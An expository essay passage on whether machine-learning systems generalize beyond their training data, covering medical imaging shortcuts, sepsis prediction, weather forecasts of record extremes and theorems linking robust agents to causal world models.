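Medical studies often report the AUC, which is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at the NIH. One trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than on new patients from the source it was trained on.

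A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and about 1% of the NIH's, so 91% of the pneumonia cases, but only 20% of the other X-rays, came from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

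Zech and colleagues tested whether this shortcut explained the result by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When the rates differed about tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

The experiment is good evidence for the critics' account of shortcuts, but the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 exaggerates how much worse the network was at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested it on patients from one hospital at a time, so that identifying the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Indiana's 0.815 is no worse than either. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, which suggests that pooling data helped. These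 comparisons are rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Later studies of medical images report both successes and failures on data from new places. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and its results at outside hospitals improved. *CheXpedition* (2020) mentions a breast cancer system that was trained only on British data and also worked on American patients. But *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports that average F1 scores were up to 0.19 lower on children's X-rays from Hainan than on a public collection from Guangzhou. The Hainan hospital used a stricter method of diagnosis, so the labels may account for part of the difference.

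In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a program that gives each patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the program on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the program caught 33% of sepsis cases there, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests, so at worst the program did no better than guessing.

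According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this program was a regression with fixed coefficients. It was therefore not a neural network, and it weighted the same measurements in the same way at every hospital. Nobody supposes that such a formula understands sepsis, and its failure is weak evidence about what larger systems can learn. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one cause of the failure may have been the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order adds little.

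The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

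Epic changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped. Local tuning adapts the program to each hospital, much as an engineer would recommend, but does not prepare it for hospitals where it has not been tuned.

### Satellite images and robots in 2026

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite and aerial pictures. Across four collections of pictures, the average accuracy of 16 networks fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. The heaviest cloud covered the whole picture, so a person might have done badly too.

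The networks' confidence is better evidence for the critics. It fell much less than their accuracy, so they often gave wrong answers with high confidence, whereas a person looking at thick cloud would at least know that the ground was hidden. Letting the networks decline the tenth of the pictures on which their confidence was lowest did not solve the problem.

Training on more relevant data did not help much either. Eight of the networks had trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs. The two groups were about equally accurate on clean pictures. When conditions changed, the satellite-trained networks were no more stable and became more overconfident. Clean accuracy also predicted the results less well than Miller's line would suggest. The networks' ranking on clean pictures partly held under medium cloud but hardly at all under medium sensor noise, though rankings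 of only 16 networks are imprecise.

Robot control programs can also fail when conditions change. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket, in which a program uses camera images and an instruction to move a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Programs with success rates above 90% on the original tasks had success rates of 0% in the hardest settings.

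*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) widened the test to 17 programs and 42 kinds of change. Success on the ordinary tasks ranged from 64% to 98.5%. It fell to 34–71% when the change was in place from the start, and to 35–82% when it came while the robot was working. Some programs still tried to grasp the soup after the experimenters had removed it, or made almost the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. Critics predict these kinds of failure, although *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that they do not by themselves prove memorisation. Most of the programs succeeded at least 90% of the time when the experimenters reworded the instruction beforehand, but the failures cast doubt on that result, because a program that ignored its instructions would also pass.

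Five programs that succeeded at least 70% of the time under each of several single changes succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time when two or three of those changes were combined. If the changes had acted independently, most of these rates would have been above 50%. There were eight tasks, though, and oddly, all five programs had success rates near one in eight (12.5%) despite being quite different. Combining the changes may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any program.

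The experimenters gave one program, π0.5, extra training with ten demonstrations under changed conditions for each of eight tasks, then tested it on different tasks. Its average success rate under such changes rose from 48% to 70%, and with obstacles in the robot's path it rose from 20% to 96%. This favours the defenders of scale, because the program applied what it had learned to other tasks after only a few demonstrations. But the tests used the same kinds of change as the demonstrations, and success rose only from 8% to 21% when the camera's calibration changed, which is the closest of these cases to a hospital's new scanner.

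## Forecasting weather more extreme than any on record

Unlike tests on photographs and X-rays, weather forecasting lets researchers compare systems fitted to past data with systems that solve the equations of the atmosphere. The equations apply to a record-breaking storm as they do to any other, but the past data may contain nothing like it.

### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how those values change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other features smaller than a box. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

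AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast contain no such equations. GraphCast takes the latest state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Twenty such steps make a five-day forecast. It learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures.

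AI weather models still depend partly on physics models. ERA5 uses a physics model to fill the gaps between observations, and AI models usually start from conditions that a physics model helped to estimate. AI therefore "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling" (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026). The comparison between the two covers only the step from today's weather to the weather of the coming days.

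### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Meteorologists grade tropical cyclones from 1 to 5 by their sustained winds. Category 3 begins at 178 kilometres an hour and Category 5 at 252. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and others on data with Category 3–5 storms removed, either worldwide or from only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

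The version trained without any storm above Category 2 could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Its overall score did not reveal this failure, because all versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather as a whole. The versions trained without strong storms in only one basin showed some skill with Category 5 storms there. This supports the defenders of scale, because the network applied what it had learned in one ocean to another, when it could have learned a separate rule for each.

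The failure counts against the network only to the extent that it could have learned about stronger storms from weaker ones. The same equations govern both, so weaker storms contain evidence of how wind, pressure and moisture interact. But nothing in the data ruled out that cyclones stop strengthening at Category 2. Messori and colleagues describe a simpler precedent from 2019, in which researchers trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, three short equations with chaotic behaviour. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on its whole range but did very badly on any part left out of training, so it had not learned the short equations that apply throughout.

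### Rain in Dubai

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km-wide square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour figure for that square in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined three AI models. Two of them, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead. The third, FuXi, had the time and place right but predicted less than 33 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm well.

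The AI models could have done this by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by what the study calls translocation, which is learning from the many equally strong storms of the same kind that the training data held from other places. To find out which they had done, the researchers changed GraphCast's training data so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never showed more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, then trained the model further. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, but it still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

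This is good evidence that rain elsewhere shaped GraphCast's forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The altered data still contained the heavy storms, but with false rainfall figures, so the model learned that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Any model that applies the same rule everywhere would have lowered its forecast. Removing the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but training GraphCast from scratch was too expensive.

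GraphCast also underestimated storms well within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues examined five storms that each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, but the five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the reason is that GraphCast smooths its forecasts. If a model predicts a narrow band of heavy rain and the band falls 100 km away, the usual error measures penalise it twice, for the rain that did not come and for the rain it missed. A broad area of moderate rain scores better. An underestimate alone therefore does not show that the model has reached the edge of its training data.

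### Records around the world

Single storms are a weak basis for general claims, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected a full year of records. For each cell of a world grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather over land broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each cell and each measurement time counts separately.

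Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi mostly predicted temperature better than HRES, and those two and Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted wind better. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the size of those that occurred. The shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the local maximum. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

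Results for some individual records are more mixed. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing better than physics models did, but forecast too gentle a drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the event suspected that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the models got the timing right by reproducing typical behavior, which may also be why they missed what was unusual about this front.

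### Why a correct forecast can look too low

Several papers from October 2026 dispute what Zhang and colleagues inferred. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a place where the record is 40 °C and the right forecast for a certain day is a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The chance of a new record is then 84%, and the best single-number forecast is 41 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, that forecast was two degrees too low, but it was not a mistake, because about one such day in 44 gets that hot.

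We can take 1,000 days like this, all with the correct forecast of 41 °C, and judge the forecaster only on the days when the temperature passed a certain level.

| Days judged | Number of days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 41.0 °C | none |
| Above 40 °C | 841 | 41.3 °C | 0.3 °C too low |
| Above 41 °C | 500 | 41.8 °C | 0.8 °C too low |
| Above 42 °C | 159 | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C too low |
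| Above 43 °C | 23 | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C too low |

A perfect forecast therefore looks worse the further the outcome lies beyond the record, the pattern that suggested a soft cap. A forecaster who predicted 43 °C every day would look excellent on the last row, even though the forecasts would be two degrees too hot on average. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by repeating the comparison on cases chosen because both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, and by counting false alarms. HRES still performed better than GraphCast.

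Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that HRES is a single simulation, so it is not directly comparable with an average. They are right, but this difference alone cannot explain HRES's lead. In the example, single simulations drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 41 °C on the 23 hottest days, and their errors would typically be larger because of the added scatter. HRES must have had better information about the record days, been biased towards extremes, or benefited from the data used to score it.

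Some evidence suggests that HRES leaned towards predicting extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the original study, compared HRES with three AI models on the same cases. HRES predicted records more often, and most of its penalty came from false alarms, while most of the AI models' penalty came from misses. Which model won depended largely on the score used. HRES tended to win when the score covered only extremes that happened, since such a score ignores false alarms. The AI models generally won on scores that also covered the other days, though one of those scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

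Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences came mainly from how high or low the forecasts were, and much less from how well they identified which days would be more extreme. A model can correctly forecast that one day will be hotter than another and still underestimate both temperatures.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random choices made during the calculation. If 42 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the predicted chance of a new one is 84%. The Brier score is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it stands. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 84% scores 0.16² ≈ 0.03 if the record falls and 0.84² ≈ 0.71 if it stands. The test includes days when the record stands, so exaggerating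 the chance of a new record does not improve a model's score.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score covers both the chance of a record and its size. The table gives the range of the four systems' improvements over the physics ensemble. "Far beyond" means two standard deviations past the record, where the standard deviation measures how much that month's extreme varies from year to year.

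| | At the old record, 2 days ahead | At the old record, 10 days ahead | Far beyond it, 2 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

The results for wind were less consistent. One system, ArchesWeatherGen, beat the physics ensemble throughout. U-Cast and Google's WeatherNext 2 beat it in two-day forecasts, but in ten-day forecasts they were almost 5% worse than the ensemble for winds far beyond the record. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse than the ensemble in two-day forecasts, even for winds at the old record.

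The AI systems' growing advantage for heat came largely from raising fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble predicted heat far beyond the record about eight times as often as it happened. There were only 28 actual cases, and on those WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble, though scoring only actual cases again favors systems that overpredict extremes. For extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 did better on the actual cases too, with about half the physics ensemble's penalty.

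Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics ensemble, while 9–17% exceeded every forecast in WeatherNext 2's ensemble. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, so most of the gap came from a fault that is easy to fix. For forecasts three days ahead, the corrected ensemble's Brier score for records was 14% better than the raw ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better.

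Rankings also depend on the reference data used to score the forecasts. Weather stations don't cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather, either ERA5 or the analysis from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, scoring the same forecasts of the same events against both references. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against ECMWF's analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

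The newer ensembles are sensitive to this as well. Measured against ECMWF's analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally fell behind the physics ensemble at the old heat record and overtook it further out. WeatherNext 2, which was trained further on ECMWF's analysis, had a clear advantage on temperature overall. Wessel and colleagues used that analysis as their main reference, and their checks against weather stations agreed with the results. The best AI ensembles' lead on record heat is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of ERA5.

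Cyclones remain difficult to forecast, largely because of the training data rather than the storms' novelty. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storms' positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But the peak winds it predicted were still too weak, because it had learned from ERA5, which understates cyclone winds.

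### New to a place or new to the model

A local record need not be new to a model trained on the whole world. Suppose a town has never passed 20 °C in January but regularly reaches 30 °C in July. A January day of 22 °C breaks the record, although the training data include that temperature there every summer and in thousands of other places. Zhang and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both defined records by place and month. Their results show how well models predict what is new to a place, but neither the AI models' failures nor their successes show whether a model can go beyond everything in its training data. Some of the 2020 records may not even have been locally new to GraphCast, because that year's forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019, two years past the cut-off for the records.

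The Dubai storm was also new to Dubai, but similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Predicting it required a concept of such storms that worked in an unfamiliar location, which counts as partial understanding in the working sense. Only the FourCastNet version trained without any strong cyclones had to forecast something absent from all its training data, and it failed. That experiment used an older model that gives single forecasts, and the October papers did not repeat the experiment with ensembles.

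*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes StormGen, a rainfall model trained without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first rainfall of each missing storm, StormGen generated many storms extreme enough to have been excluded. But the researchers had also set it to produce extreme storms, and generating a severe storm on request is easier than predicting when one will occur.

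A model can also predict that an extreme is coming without getting the frequency of such extremes right. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), an AI model was trained on 100 years of weather simulated by a physics model. When it simulated 50,000 summers on its own, it got the temperature of even a once-in-a-decade heatwave wrong. Yet its short forecasts were good enough to identify which of 400 physics simulations were heading for severe heat. Lancelin and colleagues copied those simulations and dropped the rest, which gave them accurate frequencies for far rarer heatwaves with as little as a hundredth of the usual computation.

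Such combinations already help with real forecasts. During the floods in northern China in July 2023, one group used Pangu-Weather to supply the large-scale weather around the area covered by a detailed physics model. According to Messori and colleagues, this extended useful warnings of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

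## Whether coping with change requires a model of causes

If Judea Pearl is right, a system that only fits past data, as AI weather models do, lacks the causal knowledge to predict what happens when someone changes things. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. This holds whatever the system's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to assume when the data leave several possible), so a helpful bias cannot replace a causal model across that range.

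### The theorems

Richens and Everitt use "causal model" to mean a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It covers both ordinary observation and interventions, which are changes someone makes from outside. In a causal model of Pearl's barometer, arrows run from air pressure to both the needle and the storm, but not from the needle to the storm. An agent is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score in the same conditions.

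Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes the best possible decision after every intervention in a very large set, the causal model can be reconstructed exactly from its decisions. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the score, including those the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions fall short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Once this shortfall, called regret, is small, the errors in the reconstruction shrink in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decision after any such intervention, and a slightly wrong model gives slightly worse decisions.

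Richens and Everitt's result applies only to tasks in which the best decision depends on the conditions, so it rules out a trivial controller that does the same thing in every state. An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, allows such a controller, although people often quote it as proof that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had the same treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused some side effects, and the doctor cannot experiment on the patients. To judge well who is at high risk, on this ward and on any other, the doctor must know roughly how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. A medical AI would need the same causal knowledge to match the doctor.

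### Reading a probability off an agent's guesses

The proof relies on finding the point at which an agent's decision switches. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. An agent has to guess Y without seeing it and scores a point for a right guess. An observer who does not know the 0.7 can find it by watching the guesses. She announces that she will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that Y is 1 is then 0.7(1 − q). The best guess is 1 while this is above one half, so a perfect agent switches its guess to 0 when

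0.7(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 2/7 ≈ 0.286

The observer raises q from zero, sees the agent's guess switch at q = 2/7, and solves p(1 − 2/7) = 0.5 to get p = 0.7. If the agent had guessed 0 from the start, the observer would have forced Y to 1 instead.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but a wrong guess near the switching point adds very little regret. If the agent's regret never exceeds 0.02 points, it can switch only between q = 0.271 and q = 0.300, and the observer's estimate will lie between 0.686 and 0.714. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the possible error.

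With more variables, the observer holds all but one fixed, works out the probabilities of the remaining one from the agent's decisions, and repeats this for each variable. If changing X alters the probabilities of Y while everything else stays the same, X is a direct cause of Y. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and recovered causal models from the agents' decisions alone.

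None of this depends on how the agent stores what it knows. An agent with a stored list of the right guess for every q would pass the test, because the 0.7 can be worked out from the list.

### Identical data, different answers

The data an agent has learned from may not reveal which way the arrows point. Suppose Y is 1 in 40% of cases and X equals Y in 90% of cases, whichever value Y has. In 1,000 cases, the agent would typically see these numbers:

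| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 360 | 40 |
| Y = 0 | 60 | 540 |

Someone now sets X to 1 and asks the agent to guess Y. If X causes Y, as a street cleaner's visit causes a wet pavement, Y will be 1 at the same rate as in the 420 cases where X was already 1. Y was 1 in 360 of those, so the best guess is Y = 1, which is right 86% of the time. If Y causes X, as an approaching storm moves a barometer, setting X doesn't change Y, which is still 1 only 40% of the time. The best guess is then Y = 0, which is right 60% of the time.

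A million cases of the same kind would show the same proportions, so the agent cannot learn which guess to make from more of this data. The wrong guess lowers its success rate by 71 percentage points if X causes Y, and by 20 if Y causes X. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with such shifts implicitly requires discovering causes. The agent could discover the direction from different data, such as cases where someone forces Y to 1. X would then be 1 in 90% of cases if Y causes X, but in the usual 42% if X causes Y.

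The example supports Pearl's claim that predicting well in ordinary conditions is not enough. But a person who had seen only the table would be stuck too, so the obstacle is the data, not neural networks. People know from other experience that barometers do not cause storms. As defenders of scale would expect, a network could also learn the right causal arrows from data that included enough interventions. Written text contains many reports of experiments.

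### How much the assumptions matter

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment. This holds for reading an X-ray or forecasting rain, but not for driving a car, because other drivers react to the agent. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to tasks like driving, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

They also assume that the agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so anything it must know to cope with announced changes it must also know to cope with unannounced ones. The assumption matters more for the claim that a causal model is enough. A driverless taxi with a perfect model of traffic would still break a new law on flashing lights if nobody had told it about the change.

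The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment with randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of being an exception. In one exception, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average. The agent's score depends only on the average, so learning about X would not improve that score.

The most demanding assumption is the range of interventions, which includes fixing, shifting or flipping any variable, and any random mixture of such changes. If each of ten yes-or-no variables can be left alone, set to 0, set to 1 or flipped, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, before any mixing. The robot tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covered 42 kinds of change. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

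The theorems therefore allow competence without comprehension in a narrow operating domain. Dennett's cuckoo chick, for example, needs no causal model of nests as long as nests stay the same. The theorems also imply that a system without an accurate causal model must do badly after at least one intervention in the full set, but not that anyone will ever make that intervention.

### Agents whose actions change their surroundings

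Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do alter their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability P of leading from a given state to a given next one. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and it must achieve each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then recover every P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

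√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The observer again looks for a switching point. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives it a choice of two goals for 100 pushes: to have the door open at most k times, or to have it open more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. As k increases, a capable robot's choice will switch when k is near 70, which reveals how often the door opens.

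For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 with goals of 100 steps and 0.02 with goals of 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on every goal of 1,000 steps must have a fairly accurate model, because its error is at most 0.065. But an agent that only ever has to get the next step right needs no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may contain no information about these probabilities.

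This kind of world model contains less causal knowledge than the models in the 2024 theorems. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, but it need not represent whether one part of a state causes another part of the same state. Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment therefore requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. Here δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The goals must also refer to the real state of the world, because even a perfect agent need not know that state if its goals refer only to what it observes.

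*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that regret be low on average over the test goals. The effects of actions can still be recovered, but counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same case under a different action) generally cannot. For example, suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with a drug and without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Both possibilities give the same recovery rates, so an agent can predict those rates perfectly without knowing which is true.

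Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are never competent at everything. They proved that, in a broad class of agents, any imperfect agent falls below any fixed standard on some long enough goal, because small losses multiply. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to get through each of 500 stages is less than 1% as likely to get through all of them.

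Lu and colleagues therefore certify a model one transition at a time, by testing the agent on goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, such as picking up a key. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices must accurately reflect the transition's probability, but the test doesn't certify the rest of the model. For goals of 100 steps, they limited the error to about 0.7%, compared with 5.3% under the 2025 theorem. The check needs a good estimate of the true probability in advance, so it suits simulators better than unknown conditions.

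In a simulated maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues' agent reliably found a key and then a door at places where its model had passed the check. When they put a pen and paper at places where the model had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. It had planned the shortest path on an inaccurate map, so these failures came from a faulty model. In general, behaviour alone would not reveal that cause. Lu and colleagues also proved that where an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

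### What a failure proves

All these theorems let us infer from a system's success that it has a model. Critics of AI usually argue from failure that a system lacks one, which is harder to establish because even a system with an accurate causal model will decide badly if it doesn't know what has changed or works out the consequences incorrectly. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions failed completely at some goals of every length tested, yet the models that the researchers recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average.

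*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to AI a distinction that psychologists use to study children and animals. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a support. They expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that competence is missing. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but never learned the grammar.

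Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limitations, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Image networks, for instance, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

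The pattern of errors can also help to separate a wrong model from other faults. Take the earlier example and suppose that Y really does cause X. A tester sets X to 1 and asks for Y, then sets Y to 1 and asks for X. Three agents that know the same table of data would answer differently:

| Agent | Guess for Y when X is set to 1 | Guess for X when Y is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that Y causes X | 0 | 1 |
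| Believes that X causes Y | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes interventions for ordinary observations | 1 | 1 |

The last two agents make the same mistake on the first question, so that mistake alone cannot show which fault caused it. The second question distinguishes the two faults because only the agent with the reversed arrow gets it wrong.

A failure is therefore good evidence of a missing or faulty model when the system had the information it needed, can do similar tasks with the same inputs and outputs, and makes the errors that a particular faulty model would produce. Firestone's best example concerns nine convolutional networks that had to classify two simple shapes as the same or different. The networks could learn to detect whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed another, so they could evidently process the pictures and give yes-or-no answers. But they stayed at or near chance on "same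 or different". On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did not do significantly better than chance after a million.

This is strong evidence about those networks, but not about every network. Firestone reports that the kind of network that mistook a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant began to classify by shape when researchers retrained it on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the right answer. The original networks could have learned to use shape, but their training pictures did not require it.

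Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers are quick to doubt that a language model's success reflects real ability, but slow to ask whether a failure has a superficial cause. In one study, researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. In another study, people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received training and feedback. With a few examples in their instructions, models did as well as people or better.

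Researchers could use such explanations to excuse any failure, so the explanations need to be tested. The supposed obstacle must be something other than the ability in question, and removing it should improve the results, as it did in both of these studies. If a system still fails after researchers have removed every obstacle they can think of, a lack of the ability becomes the more likely explanation.

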